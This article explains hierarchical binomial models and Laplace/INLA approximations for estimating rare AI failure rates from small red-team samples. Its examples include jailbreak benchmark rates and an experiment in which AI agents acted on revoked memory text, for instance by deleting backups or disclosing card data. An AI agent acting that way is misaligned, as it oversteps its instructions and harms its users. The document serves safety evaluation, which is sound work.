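# Laplace approximations for sparse failure counts, and what their limits mean for estimating rare AI failure rates from small red-team samples

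## What is a hierarchical binomial model, and why fit one to red-team results?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how, and how often, it fails. People or other AI models send it prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, and a person or program judges whether each response is a failure. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacks that worked. A hierarchical binomial model estimates failure rates for several kinds of attack at once from the counts of attacks and failures, using the results for each kind to refine the estimates for the others.

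Evaluators need such a model because their samples are small. They typically have a few dozen to a few hundred attempts in each of several attack categories and see almost no failures in most of them, but must still estimate a failure rate for each. More data can be expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single task in some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars. The eight public test suites reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) are not large either, ranging from 250 to 2,100 items. Kaur calculates that a run of 520 prompts without a failure is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

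For a picture of what the counts look like, take *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents go on acting on text in their memory after someone has revoked it. With a rule in the prompt but no other defence, five scenarios of 180 attempts each came out like this:

| Scenario | Failures in 180 | Observed rate | Log-odds of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup deletion | 83 | 46.1% | −0.16 |
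| Card disclosure | 25 | 13.9% | −1.82 |
| Over-limit transfer | 7 | 3.9% | −3.21 |
| Waiver of multi-factor login | 1 | 0.6% | −5.19 |
| Compliance log deletion | 0 | 0.0% | −∞ |

The five rows together contain 116 failures in 900 attempts, or 12.9%. That figure is close to the rate for card disclosure but badly wrong for the other four. Backup deletion alone accounts for 83 of the failures. The zero in the last row is no better as an estimate, because 180 attempts without a failure do not show that failure is impossible.

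### The model

A *trial* is one attempt to make the system fail, scored as a failure if the attack succeeds and as no failure otherwise. A *group* is a set of trials, such as one row of the table, that the evaluator assumes share one *failure rate*.

Evaluators need to say what they count as a trial, because the same test can yield very different rates. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate a user experiences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for an automated attacker. In areas such as cyber and influence operations, single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in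 most scenarios. Kaur also counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last answer.

The model works with failure rates on the scale of *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)), also called the logit. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 1% has −4.6, and a rate of 0.1% has −6.9. Log-odds can take any value, so a normal distribution can describe how they vary without ever implying a rate below zero or above one. The price is the −∞ in the table. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which fits straight lines to the log-odds of observed attack success rates, gets round this by replacing a rate of zero with 1/(2N) for N trials, so that 0 in 180 would become 1 in 360. A hierarchical binomial model needs no such patch. It applies the log-odds to the unknown true rate and leaves the counts as they are:

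y_g ~ Binomial(n_g, p_g)

logit(p_g) = β + u_g

u_g ~ N(0, σ²)

Here y_g is the number of failures in the n_g trials of group g, and p_g is that group's failure rate. β is the log-odds of failure in a typical group, and u_g is the difference between group g's log-odds and β. The third line states that these differences are normally distributed with variance σ², the *between-group variance*. If σ is 0.1, about 95% of groups have odds of failure within roughly 20% of the typical group's. If σ is 1, about 95% have odds between one-seventh and seven times the typical group's.

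The model is also used outside AI. *Pool binary trials*, a tutorial for the statistics program Stan, applies it to baseball hits, and *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* (2018) applies a close relative to clinical trials with few adverse events. Luettgau and colleagues write it out for AI evaluations. The model is easy to extend with more u terms. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a version to 20,812 scored attacks with separate u terms for the risk domain, the instruction template and the target model.

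### Prior, posterior and credible interval

In the Bayesian form of the model, β and σ each need a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which values the evaluator thinks plausible before seeing the counts. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed counts under each possible value of the unknowns, then rescales the result to add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the distribution of β, σ and every u_g given the data and the prior.

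With few failures, the prior matters a lot, and one borrowed from another field can be badly wrong. The baseball tutorial gives β a normal prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between about 5% and 73%. That range is sensible for batters, but a failure rate of one in a thousand would lie almost six standard deviations below the mean. The tutorial warns readers to change the prior for other uses. For σ, it uses the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 1. The clinical-trial paper uses the same shape with scale 0.5 for the spread of treatment effects, which gives values above 0.98 a prior probability of 5%.

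A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. For the log-deletion row alone, with a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the central interval runs from 0.01% to 2.0%. A 95% confidence interval instead comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people often read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. They also point out that the textbook confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when there are no failures, because the standard error is then zero.

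### Separate, pooled and partially pooled estimates

One way to handle several groups is to estimate each from its own trials alone. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, did this for 100 harmful prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, with an independent prior for each prompt. This approach has a drawback when trials are few. Their prior in effect adds half a failure and half a refusal to each prompt's counts, so a prompt that the system refuses ten times out of ten gets an estimated failure rate of 4.5%. The estimate would be the same even if the system had also refused the other 99 prompts every time.

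The opposite approach is to treat all groups as one, which produced the 12.9% above. *Partial pooling*, or *borrowing of strength*, lies between the two. Each group keeps its own rate, but its estimate moves from the observed rate towards the common one by an amount that depends on σ. At σ = 0, all groups share a single pooled rate. As σ grows without limit, the results approach those from estimating each group separately.

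A related model uses a Beta distribution (a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1) instead of the normal distribution, and has an exact formula for a group's estimated rate. Given the common rate, the estimate is a weighted mean of the group's observed rate and the common rate. *Rgbp* (2016) gives the common rate a weight of r/(r+n), where n is the number of trials in the group and r is larger the more alike the groups are. With 180 trials, the common rate gets a tenth of the weight if r = 20 and half if r = 180.

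The log-odds model has only a rough equivalent. The weight on the group's own data is proportional to n·p(1−p), the *information per group*, and the weight on the common mean is proportional to 1/σ². With 180 trials and a failure rate of 1%, the information is about 1.8, close to the expected number of failures. The group's own data then get roughly 30% of the weight if σ is 0.5, and almost 90% if σ is 2. So a group with 180 trials can still depend mostly on the other groups, because the weight on its own data depends on how many failures are expected, and here that number is small.

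The baseball data can show whether borrowing helps because they include each player's results for the rest of the season. The tutorial estimates hit rates for 18 players from their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. The separate estimates run from 0.17 to 0.40, the partially pooled estimates run from 0.24 to 0.29, and the pooled estimate is 0.27 for everyone. The separate estimates miss a player's later rate by about 0.06 on average, and the partially pooled ones by about 0.03. A single pooled rate does about as well as partial pooling, which is unsurprising because 45 attempts per player are hardly enough to tell the players apart (the 80% credible interval for σ runs from 0.03 to 0.32).

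Partial pooling lowers the average error over all groups by moving extreme estimates towards the middle, but it can make the estimate for a truly extreme group worse. Roberto Clemente hit 0.40 in his first 45 attempts. Partial pooling cut that estimate to 0.29, and he then hit 0.35 for the rest of the season. This is a bigger concern in safety testing than in baseball, because the category where the system really does fail more often is usually the one that matters most.

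The amount of borrowing between groups that red-team data justify depends on the test. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), unsafe responses to plain harmful prompts ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content, a gap of 2.8 in log-odds. When testers added jailbreak techniques, the rates across hazard categories ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, a gap of only 0.5. A hierarchical model could therefore borrow much more across categories in the jailbreak test than in the plain-prompt test. Evaluators can also fit both kinds of model and compare them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this for success rates on five laboratory tasks, and selected a partially pooled model using cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of the fit.

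### Why the calculation needs an approximation

All this presupposes that someone can compute the posterior, and that is harder than the three lines of the model suggest. Nobody observes u_g. To find out how well some pair of values for β and σ fits the counts in group g, one has to consider every value u_g might have, work out the probability of the counts for each, and add these up in proportion to how likely each value is. That sum is an integral:

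L_g(β, σ) = ∫ Binomial(y_g | n_g, p) · N(u | 0, σ²) du, with p = 1/(1 + e^−(β+u))

For a group with no failures, the binomial factor is (1 + e^(β+u))^(−n_g). The integral of this factor times a normal curve has no closed form, meaning no formula in standard functions. The corresponding integral with a Beta distribution does have a closed form, which makes that version convenient.

The five scenarios above would need five such integrals for each pair of β and σ, and then a further integration over β and σ. A computer can do this by brute force. In a model like the one in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, each attack belongs to a risk domain, a template and a target model at once, so the integral no longer splits into small separate pieces, and brute force soon becomes infeasible.

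The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many random samples from the posterior. It can be slow, and the samples sometimes fail to converge. The *Laplace approximation* is faster. It replaces the curve being integrated with a normal curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there, and whose integral is known exactly. According to *NoLimits.jl* (2026), a paper on software that offers the method, the approximation is accurate when the posterior of the u terms is close to normal and there are not too many of them.

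### The other Laplace

Evaluators also use Laplace's *rule of succession*, which is easy to confuse with the Laplace approximation. The rule estimates a failure rate as (y+1)/(n+2), which is the fraction of failures after adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary non-failure to the data. For 0 failures in 180 trials, it gives 1/182, or 0.55%. *A Natural Law of Succession* recounts Laplace's own example, in which the sun had risen on all 1,826,213 recorded days, so the rule puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

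Laplace's rule of succession gives the exact posterior mean for one group under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same posterior for small evaluations. The rule involves no σ, no information from other groups and no difficult integral, so the errors of the Laplace approximation don't affect it. Its weakness is the prior. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rule's estimate of 0.55% after 180 clean trials is 55 times too high, and almost all of the excess comes from the imaginary failure that the rule adds to the data.

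A team that reports rule-of-succession estimates and a team that fits a hierarchical model by Laplace approximation can therefore both be wrong about the same rare failure, for unrelated reasons. To judge the second team's estimate, we need to know when the normal curve approximates the real one poorly, and how large the error is. We also need to know whether those conditions hold for red-team estimates of rare failures, given the sample sizes and software that evaluators actually use.

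## How does a Laplace approximation replace the exact calculation?

A Laplace approximation replaces a group's integral using only two numbers, the height of the curve at its peak and how sharply the curve bends there. The idea dates from a 1774 paper by Pierre-Simon Laplace. *Bayesian Computing with INLA* (Rue, Riebler and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a key tool for difficult integrals until MCMC arrived in the early 1990s and made it unfashionable.

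### The derivation for one group

Take a single group with y failures in n trials, and some fixed pair of values for β and σ. Write the function inside the integral as exp(g(u)), where

g(u) = y(β+u) − n·log(1 + e^(β+u)) − u²/(2σ²) + a constant

The first two terms come from the binomial probability of the counts, and the third comes from the normal distribution of u. The approximation then takes four steps.

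1. Find the peak. The slope of g is g′(u) = y − np − u/σ², where p is the failure rate that corresponds to u. The slope is zero at û = σ²(y − np̂), where p̂ is the failure rate at the peak. Since p̂ itself depends on û, a computer solves this by repeated improvement of a guess.
2. Measure the curvature there. Differentiating again gives H = −g″(û) = np̂(1−p̂) + 1/σ².
3. Replace g with a parabola. A Taylor expansion around û has a constant term, a term in (u−û), a term in (u−û)² and so on. The term in (u−û) vanishes because the slope at the peak is zero. Dropping everything beyond the square leaves g(u) ≈ g(û) − ½H(u−û)².
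4. Integrate. The exponential of a downward parabola is a normal curve with variance 1/H, whose area is known exactly:

∫ exp(g(u)) du ≈ exp(g(û)) · √(2π/H)

The two parts of H are the information per group and 1/σ², the same quantities that set the weights in partial pooling. Both are positive for every u, so g has exactly one peak, even for a group with no failures. In such a group, the binomial factor alone would keep rising as u falls towards −∞, but the normal distribution of u keeps the peak at a finite value.

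The card-disclosure scenario had 25 failures in 180 attempts. Suppose σ is 1 and β is −3, which gives a typical failure rate of 4.7%. The peak is then at û = 1.12, which corresponds to a failure rate of 13.3%, slightly below the observed 13.9%. The information is 20.7 and 1/σ² is 1, so H is 21.7. The formula gives a probability of 0.0095 that a group drawn at random from this population produces exactly 25 failures in 180 attempts. The exact value is only about 0.3% higher.

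The error is this small because the group has many failures. Rue and colleagues give the general result that the formula's relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as data about the same unknown accumulate. With 250 failures in 1,800 attempts, the error in the example would be about 0.03%.

That guarantee holds only when data accumulate on a fixed set of unknowns, but in a hierarchical model each new group adds a new u. Rue and colleagues point this out and say that theory for the realistic case is largely an unsolved problem. So an evaluator who adds fifty new attack categories with 180 trials each has fifty more integrals, each with its own error. The approximation becomes exact as the information within each group grows, or as σ shrinks to zero. In the second case, the function under the integral is almost the same as the normal distribution of u that it started from.

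### One normal curve, two uses

The area of the fitted curve and its shape answer different questions.

The area approximates one group's likelihood for β and σ, which is the probability of that group's observed counts given those two values. Repeating the four steps for every group and multiplying the areas approximates the likelihood for the whole table. Repeating this for other values of β and σ shows which pairs fit the counts well. Only comparisons between pairs matter, so if the approximation were 5% too low for every pair, the conclusions about β and σ would be unchanged. An error that is larger for some values of σ than for others distorts those conclusions.

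Given β and σ, a normal distribution approximates the group's own posterior for the log-odds. For card disclosure, it has a mean of −1.88 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Converted to rates, its 95% interval runs from 9.1% to 18.9%.

The same curve can be good for one purpose and worse for the other. A normal curve is symmetric, so its mean is at its peak. The true posterior for card disclosure has a slightly longer tail towards low rates, which puts its mean about 0.016 below its peak on the log-odds scale. This difference is trivial here, but software developers have put a lot of work into correcting it for harder cases.

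### Software that maximises the approximate likelihood

The simplest way to use the area is to search for the values of β and σ that maximize the approximate likelihood. This is maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian estimation, since β and σ have no priors. The function glmer does this in lme4, an R package for *mixed models*, the usual name for hierarchical models outside Bayesian statistics.

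*Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Ly, Christensen and colleagues) describes the calculation as two nested loops. For each candidate pair of β and σ, the inner loop finds the peaks by repeated weighted least squares, halving its step whenever a step makes the fit worse. The outer loop then adjusts β and σ. The nAGQ setting determines how the integral is approximated. Its default value of 1 selects the Laplace approximation, and larger values select adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a more accurate numerical method. An analyst who fits failure counts with glmer's default settings is therefore using a Laplace approximation.

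Setting nAGQ to 0 gives a faster but cruder version, which finds β and the u terms together in the inner loop instead of integrating over u for each value of β. By default, glmer uses this version for a first search and then switches to the Laplace approximation.

Ly and colleagues check the approximation on counts of lung disease cases in 15 herds of cattle. They plot the true curve for each herd against the normal curve that replaces it, and the two are nearly indistinguishable. But infection in those herds was not rare. In the fitted model, the rate in a typical herd falls from about 20% in the first period to 5% in the last.

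An older method, *penalized quasi-likelihood* (PQL), is rougher still. It starts from the same expansion but ignores how the curvature term changes with the fitted rates, which reduces the problem to repeatedly fitting an ordinary linear model. A 1993 paper by Norman Breslow and David Clayton popularized it. Fong, Rue and Wakefield (2009), in *Bayesian inference for generalized linear mixed models*, compared it with a Bayesian approximation on seizure counts from 59 people with epilepsy. In the simplest of three models, PQL estimated the spread between patients at 0.53 (standard error 0.06) and the Bayesian method at 0.56 (standard error 0.08). Part of that gap comes from the priors. They also quote Breslow's 2005 judgment that PQL still did remarkably well in many practical situations.

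With any of these versions, maximum likelihood gives a single value of σ, and the analyst then computes the groups' estimates as if that value were known. This is a strong assumption with five attack scenarios, since five groups provide little information about how much groups vary.

### INLA, step by step

Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) keeps the uncertainty about σ. Håvard Rue, Sara Martino and Nicolas Chopin introduced it in 2009, and the R package R-INLA implements it. Because β and all the u terms have normal priors, INLA handles them together with one many-dimensional normal approximation. It handles σ, which has no normal prior, separately. *Integrated Nested Laplace Approximations (INLA)* (Martino and Riebler, 2019) describes the method in four steps, which look like this for a table of failure counts.

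**Approximate the posterior of σ.** Write x for β and all the u terms together. By the definition of conditional probability, the following is true for any value of x:

p(σ | y) = p(x, σ | y) / p(x | σ, y)

The top of the fraction is easy to calculate up to a constant, because it is the priors multiplied by the binomial probabilities. The bottom is hard to calculate, so INLA replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. INLA then evaluates the fraction at that peak, where the normal distribution should fit best. This is another form of the formula from the one-group derivation, because the height of a normal curve at its peak is √(H/2π), and dividing by that is the same as multiplying by √(2π/H).

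The software finds the value of σ with the highest approximate posterior and places grid points on either side of it, working on the scale of log(1/σ²), where the posterior is closer to normal. The settings in *Package 'INLA'* (Rue, Lindgren and Krainski, 2025) space the points 0.75 standard deviations apart and end the grid once the log posterior has dropped by 6 from its peak. If the posterior is roughly normal on that scale, this gives nine values of σ.

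A grid takes little computation with one σ, but the number of points multiplies with each additional σ. At five points each, three σs need 125 combinations. For more than two σs, R-INLA uses a sparser pattern of points around the peak. This would apply to the framing experiment on red-team instructions, which has three sets of u terms.

**Approximate each group's log-odds at each value of σ.** There are three classic options:

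- *Gaussian.* Read the group's mean and variance off the many-dimensional normal approximation that the first step has already produced. This costs almost nothing, but Rue and Martino found in 2007 that it was not accurate enough.
- *Full Laplace.* Fix the group's log-odds at some value, fit a new normal approximation to all the other unknowns, and apply the fraction from the first step again. Repeat for a range of values. The result can be lopsided, because it traces the curve point by point instead of assuming a shape. This is the "nested" approximation in INLA's name, and with thousands of groups it is expensive.
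- *Simplified Laplace.* Expand the full Laplace result around its peak and keep two corrections to the Gaussian, one for its location and one for its skewness. A skew-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with one tail stretched, then stands in for the full calculation.

Rue and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show how much the choice of approximation can matter. It has two related unknowns with one trial each, and both trials are successes. The Gaussian approximation puts the posterior in the wrong place and misses its skewness. The full Laplace approximation follows the true posterior closely and is slightly off only where the curve bends abruptly.

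**Add up the results.** The group's final posterior is a weighted sum over the grid:

p(u | y) ≈ Σ_k p(u | σ_k, y) · w_k

The weight w_k is the approximate posterior probability of σ_k from the first step. For card disclosure, with β held at −3 for simplicity, the group's posterior peaks at a failure rate of 11.7% if σ is 0.5, 13.3% if σ is 1, and 13.7% if σ is 2. The final answer averages these curves, weighting each by how well its σ fits the whole table. An error in the first step therefore gives the wrong weight to strong or weak borrowing, which affects every group's estimate.

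According to its manual, R-INLA gives the intercept β a prior precision of zero by default, which is a flat prior over all log-odds. If every group in the table has zero failures, the likelihood stays close to 1 however far β falls, so a flat prior leaves no proper posterior to approximate. The user has to supply a proper prior for β.

### What R-INLA does by default now

Descriptions of R-INLA differ on which option it uses in the third step because the default has changed. Martino and Riebler name simplified Laplace, as does *Control variables in control.inla for use in inla*, an older reference page on the R-INLA project's site. According to the package's change log on R-universe, the default was for a time simplified Laplace for models with fewer than 5,000 unknowns and a mixture of methods for larger ones.

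All of these are out of date. *inlabru* (Lindgren, Bachl and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Rue, reports that the default since version 22.11.22 has been the Gaussian option with a corrected mean. The 2025 manual lists the strategy only as "auto", but users can still choose simplified or full Laplace. *ISBO* (2026), a paper on a search method for spatial data, builds on the same corrected-Gaussian version.

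Van Niekerk, Krainski and colleagues (2022), in *A new avenue for Bayesian inference with INLA*, explain the correction, which uses a technique called variational Bayes. It keeps the variance from the Laplace approximation and moves only the centre. For one group, it looks for the centre m that minimises

E[−log Binomial(y | n, p)] + m²/(2σ²)

where the average E is over a normal distribution for u with mean m and variance 1/H. The first term penalises a poor fit to the counts across the whole width of the curve, whereas the original peak depends on the fit at a single point. The second term penalises distance from the common mean. In the card-disclosure example, this moves the centre down by about 0.016, which is almost exactly the gap between the peak and the true mean. For models with many unknowns, the software corrects a selected few directly and passes the effect on to the rest.

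Van Niekerk and colleagues say that the corrected means are about as accurate as those from the full nested method. But at any single value of σ, the group's posterior is still a symmetric normal curve, and only the weighted sum over σ can make the final result lopsided. This matters more for an upper limit on a failure rate than for its average, because the upper limit depends on the tail. The correction also comes after the step that approximates the posterior of σ, so it doesn't improve the weights, for which a separate correction exists.

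"Fitted with INLA" therefore doesn't fully describe a published analysis. Analyses run with default settings in 2019 and 2026 probably used different approximations for the groups' rates, and error figures measured on the old default may not apply to the new one.

### Why people accept an approximation

The main reason is speed. Fong and colleagues timed INLA against MCMC runs long enough to give similar precision:

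| Model | INLA | MCMC |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure counts, 59 patients (three versions) | 1 to 2 seconds | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Breast cancer rates by age and birth cohort | 45 seconds | 15 hours |
| Spinal bone density, 230 subjects | 5 seconds | 40 hours |

These figures were measured in 2009, on the computers of the time. The seizure models ran in JAGS, a general-purpose MCMC program, and the other two used a sampler built into the INLA software. Stan, which came later, uses a different sampling method, so the table is a poor guide to the gap today. The gap in the table still explains why INLA spread. Van Niekerk and colleagues count more than 250 studies that used INLA on COVID-19 alone.

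In more recent timing tests, Van Niekerk and colleagues simulated 10,000 students answering 20 questions each, a structure much like that of many AI systems facing the same set of prompts. The older form of INLA took 226 seconds to fit these data and the current form took 74. They also fitted answers from 24,956 Brazilian students to a 45-question mathematics exam, over a million yes-or-no outcomes, in just over six minutes on a large server. They compared INLA only with its earlier version, so the results don't show how long MCMC would take.

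Some newer software uses Laplace methods as a fallback. The documentation page *inference modes* for the R package tulpa describes an automatic setting that picks the most reliable method likely to finish. It uses a full sampler unless sampling would take too long, in which case it uses a nested Laplace approximation.

By that rule, teams would use the sampler for most red-team tables. Five scenarios with 180 attempts each are a small data set, and even in 2009 a model with 59 groups took only minutes to fit. Speed is a good reason to use the Laplace approximation when a team has to fit the model many times, for example to compare alternative groupings or to refit after every new batch of attacks. Rue and colleagues argue that slow fitting discourages this kind of checking and leads people to avoid Bayesian methods altogether.

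The drawback of a Laplace approximation is an error that more computing time doesn't remove. An MCMC user who doubts a result can shrink the random error by running the sampler for longer. The error of a given Laplace approximation depends on the counts and the model, so running it again gives the same answer. Fong and colleagues recommended INLA but found it less accurate for binomial data with few trials per group, and they called for tools that would warn users when it is inaccurate.

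## Why does the approximation fail when failures are sparse?

The Laplace approximation replaces a curve with a normal one, so it is accurate only when the original curve is close to normal. A group without failures has a lopsided posterior, and the errors from many sparse groups add up. A large σ also removes the part of the model that would otherwise keep each group's curve close to normal. The resulting errors can make a system look either more dangerous or safer than the data imply.

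### Information per group

The fitted parabola matches the curvature of a group's curve at its peak, which is the sum of the information per group, n·p(1−p), and 1/σ². The first thing it leaves out is a cubic term, which makes one side of the true curve steeper than the other. If I stands for the information, the skewness of the group's posterior (zero for a symmetric curve) is roughly

−I(1−2p) / (I + 1/σ²)^(3/2)

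The number of trials enters this formula only through the information, I. I is roughly 1 for both a thousand trials at a failure rate of 0.1% and 20 trials at 5%, so the number of trials alone is a poor guide to whether the approximation is safe.

The skewness is small if I is large, because the binomial part is then close to normal by itself. The card-disclosure scenario, with an information of 20.7, has a skewness of about −0.15. The skewness is also small if 1/σ² is much larger than I, because the group's curve is then mostly the normal distribution that the model assumed. The approximation works poorly in between, when I is too small for the binomial part to look normal but large enough, compared with 1/σ², to skew the curve.

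### A group with no failures

For a group with no failures, the binomial probability is highest at log-odds of −∞, and Rue and colleagues say this is why zero counts are hard for Laplace methods. *Improving the INLA approach for approximate Bayesian inference for latent Gaussian models* (Ferkingstad and Rue, 2015) plots the log-likelihood of a single trial and shows how flat it becomes at extreme log-odds. A record with no failures is evidence against high failure rates, but we can't use it to tell a rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

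The posterior for such a group is asymmetric. It follows the tail of the normal distribution across groups on the low side, where the likelihood is flat, and falls off quickly on the high side because of the data. A normal curve has the same width on both sides, so it can't match this shape.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials of one attack and sees no failures. Across groups, the log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, so the typical failure rate is 4.7%. The peak of the group's curve is at −4.19, a rate of 1.5%. The information there is 0.29 and 1/σ² is 0.25, which gives the normal curve a standard deviation of 1/√0.54, or 1.36. Numerical integration gives the exact posterior:

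| | Normal curve | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | −4.19 | −4.61 |
| Standard deviation | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 0.1% to 17.8% | 0.05% to 9.1% |
| Mean failure rate | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Probability that a random group has 0 failures in 20 | 42.1% | 41.7% |

The normal curve has almost exactly the right width, but it is centered too high and has a long upper tail that the true posterior lacks. Its upper limit is about twice the correct one, so the plain approximation overstates the risk for a group like this. In safety testing, overstating risk is safer than understating it, but it can still mislead a team choosing which attack category to investigate next.

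The last row is the integral used to estimate β and σ, and there the approximation is only 0.8% too high. This accuracy is partly luck, because two errors nearly cancel in this example. Leaving out the cubic term would by itself make the approximate integral about 10% too low, and leaving out the fourth-power term would make it about 11% too high. An accurate integral is therefore not evidence that the interval for the group is accurate.

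Adding trials does little to fix the problem if none produces a failure. With no failures in 200 trials, the peak moves down to a rate of 0.34%. The lower rate offsets most of the gain from the extra trials, so the information rises only from 0.29 to 0.67. Both upper limits are much lower than before, but the normal curve's limit of 2.5% is still nearly twice the exact limit of 1.4%.

Lopsidedness affects the approximation's accuracy in other models too. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) derives a correction to the normal curve from the third derivatives of the log posterior at its peak, and finds that the correction improves accuracy by an order of magnitude.

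### Small errors add up across groups

A 0.8% error in one integral is harmless, but the errors from all the groups multiply in the likelihood for β and σ. These errors cancel out only if they are the same for every value of σ.

*A sequential reduction method for inference in generalized linear mixed models* (2013) notes that the approximation usually estimates the difference in log-likelihood between two nearby points much more accurately than the log-likelihood itself. It adds that when there are about as many unknowns as observations, even the shape of the approximate likelihood may be wrong.

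In the 20-trial example with σ = 2, the approximate integral is 0.8% too high for a group with no failures and 2.4% too low for a group with one. With σ = 0.5, it is about 0.2% too high for both. Across 100 groups of 20 trials, 60 with no failures and 40 with one, and with β kept at −3, these errors multiply to make σ = 2 look about half as plausible, relative to σ = 0.5, as it should. With 400 groups in the same proportions, it looks about a twentieth as plausible as it should.

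The genuine evidence about σ also grows with the number of groups, so the estimate settles on a value that is too low rather than drifting to zero. Adding groups doesn't fix the problem, because the reported uncertainty shrinks around that wrong value. The direction of the error depends on the mix of counts, and in a table with almost all clean groups, the error in this comparison would favour the larger σ. The estimate is usually too low, though. Ferkingstad and Rue report that, in their general experience with difficult yes-or-no data, INLA underestimates variances but gets the means of coefficients such as β roughly right.

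*On the error in Laplace approximations of high-dimensional integrals* (Ogden, 2018) shows that the error in the log-likelihood is of the order of the sum of 1/n over all groups, where n is the number of trials in each group. One very large group therefore can't make up for many small ones. In Ogden's extreme case, where all groups but one are tiny, the error grows without limit as small groups are added, even if the large group has a huge number of trials.

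Ogden (2016), in *On asymptotic validity of naive inference with an approximate likelihood*, analyses almost exactly the model used here, with the mean log-odds fixed at zero. The random error in the estimate of σ shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, while the error from the approximation shrinks with the square of the number of trials per group and is not reduced by adding groups. The approximation error therefore stays negligible only if trials per group grow faster than the fourth root of the number of groups. With sixteen times as many groups, for example, each group needs more than twice as many trials. If trials grow more slowly, confidence intervals contain the true σ less and less often as groups are added, which Ogden confirmed by simulation. This refuted a 2009 conjecture by the inventors of INLA that any growth in trials per group would be enough.

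Bianconcini (2014), in *Asymptotic properties of adaptive maximum likelihood estimators in latent variable models*, reaches a similar conclusion for a broader family of models. The estimation error is the larger of two terms, one that shrinks with more groups and one that shrinks only with more observations per group.

Stringer and Bilodeau (2022), in *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, turn this kind of result into a practical rule. For M groups, the smallest with m observations, they recommend at least

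k = ⌈(3/2)·log_m(M) − 2⌉

quadrature points, where the brackets mean rounding up, and advise against the Laplace approximation whenever k is more than 1. This amounts to avoiding it when the number of groups exceeds the square of the number of trials in the smallest group. A hundred groups of 7 fail the test, since 49 is less than 100, and a hundred groups of 14 pass.

The rule is easy to apply, but it is too lenient for rare failures because it is based on the number of trials rather than the information they provide. At a failure rate near 50%, where Ogden's model is centred, each trial contributes 0.25 to the information. At 1% it contributes about 0.01, so a group needs roughly 25 times as many trials to reach the same information. By this rule, 20 trials per group would be enough for up to 400 groups, including groups like the clean one whose upper limit was off by a factor of two. This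 is partly because the rule concerns estimates of β and σ, not intervals for single groups. It also describes how the error shrinks as trials accumulate, not how large it is to begin with.

Ogden (2018) suggests reading n as an "effective sample size" for each group's unknown. If Stringer and Bilodeau's rule used information instead of trials, a group with 180 trials and a 1% failure rate would count as 1.8 observations, and the Laplace approximation would be inadvisable under the rule with as few as four groups. Stringer and Bilodeau don't propose this substitution, and it may be too strict, but it shows how much the result depends on whether n measures trials or information.

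### A large σ leaves each group exposed

When σ is large, the normal distribution across groups is nearly flat over the plausible range, so the shape of each group's posterior depends on its own sparse counts. The same 20 clean trials, with the mean log-odds still at −3, give these upper ends of the 95% interval:

| σ | 1/σ² | Information at the peak | Upper limit, normal curve | Upper limit, exact |
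|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 17.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 36.7% | 7.0% |

As σ grows, the exact limit hardly changes because the 20 trials without a failure still rule out high rates. The limit from the normal curve quadruples because the curve widens in both directions, when it should widen only towards lower rates. A σ of 4 would be extreme, since the odds of failure would then commonly differ between groups by a factor of thousands, but the error is already substantial at σ = 2.

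May, Simpson and Michael (2026) found the same effect while mapping tree species in *A reduced rank model for spatial categorical data with many classes*. They use Laplace approximations to propose moves that an MCMC sampler accepts or rejects, so a poor approximation lowers the acceptance rate. The rate was workable unless the prior variance of the spatial effects was very large. May and colleagues explain that a large variance produces extreme log-odds, and therefore probabilities close to 0 or 1. The posterior then becomes skewed, with its mean further from zero than its peak. The 20-trial group has the same pattern, with an exact mean of −4.61 and a peak of −4.19.

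Ferkingstad and Rue also find that INLA becomes inaccurate when groups borrow very little strength from one another. The data must then determine nearly as many unknowns as there are groups. Borrowing reduces this effective number of unknowns because similar groups behave partly like repeated measurements of the same thing. Rue and colleagues use this argument to explain why Laplace methods often work well even in models with thousands of unknowns.

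Unfortunately, separate estimates for each attack category also matter most when σ is large. If all categories had nearly the same failure rate, an evaluator could use a single pooled rate and lose little accuracy.

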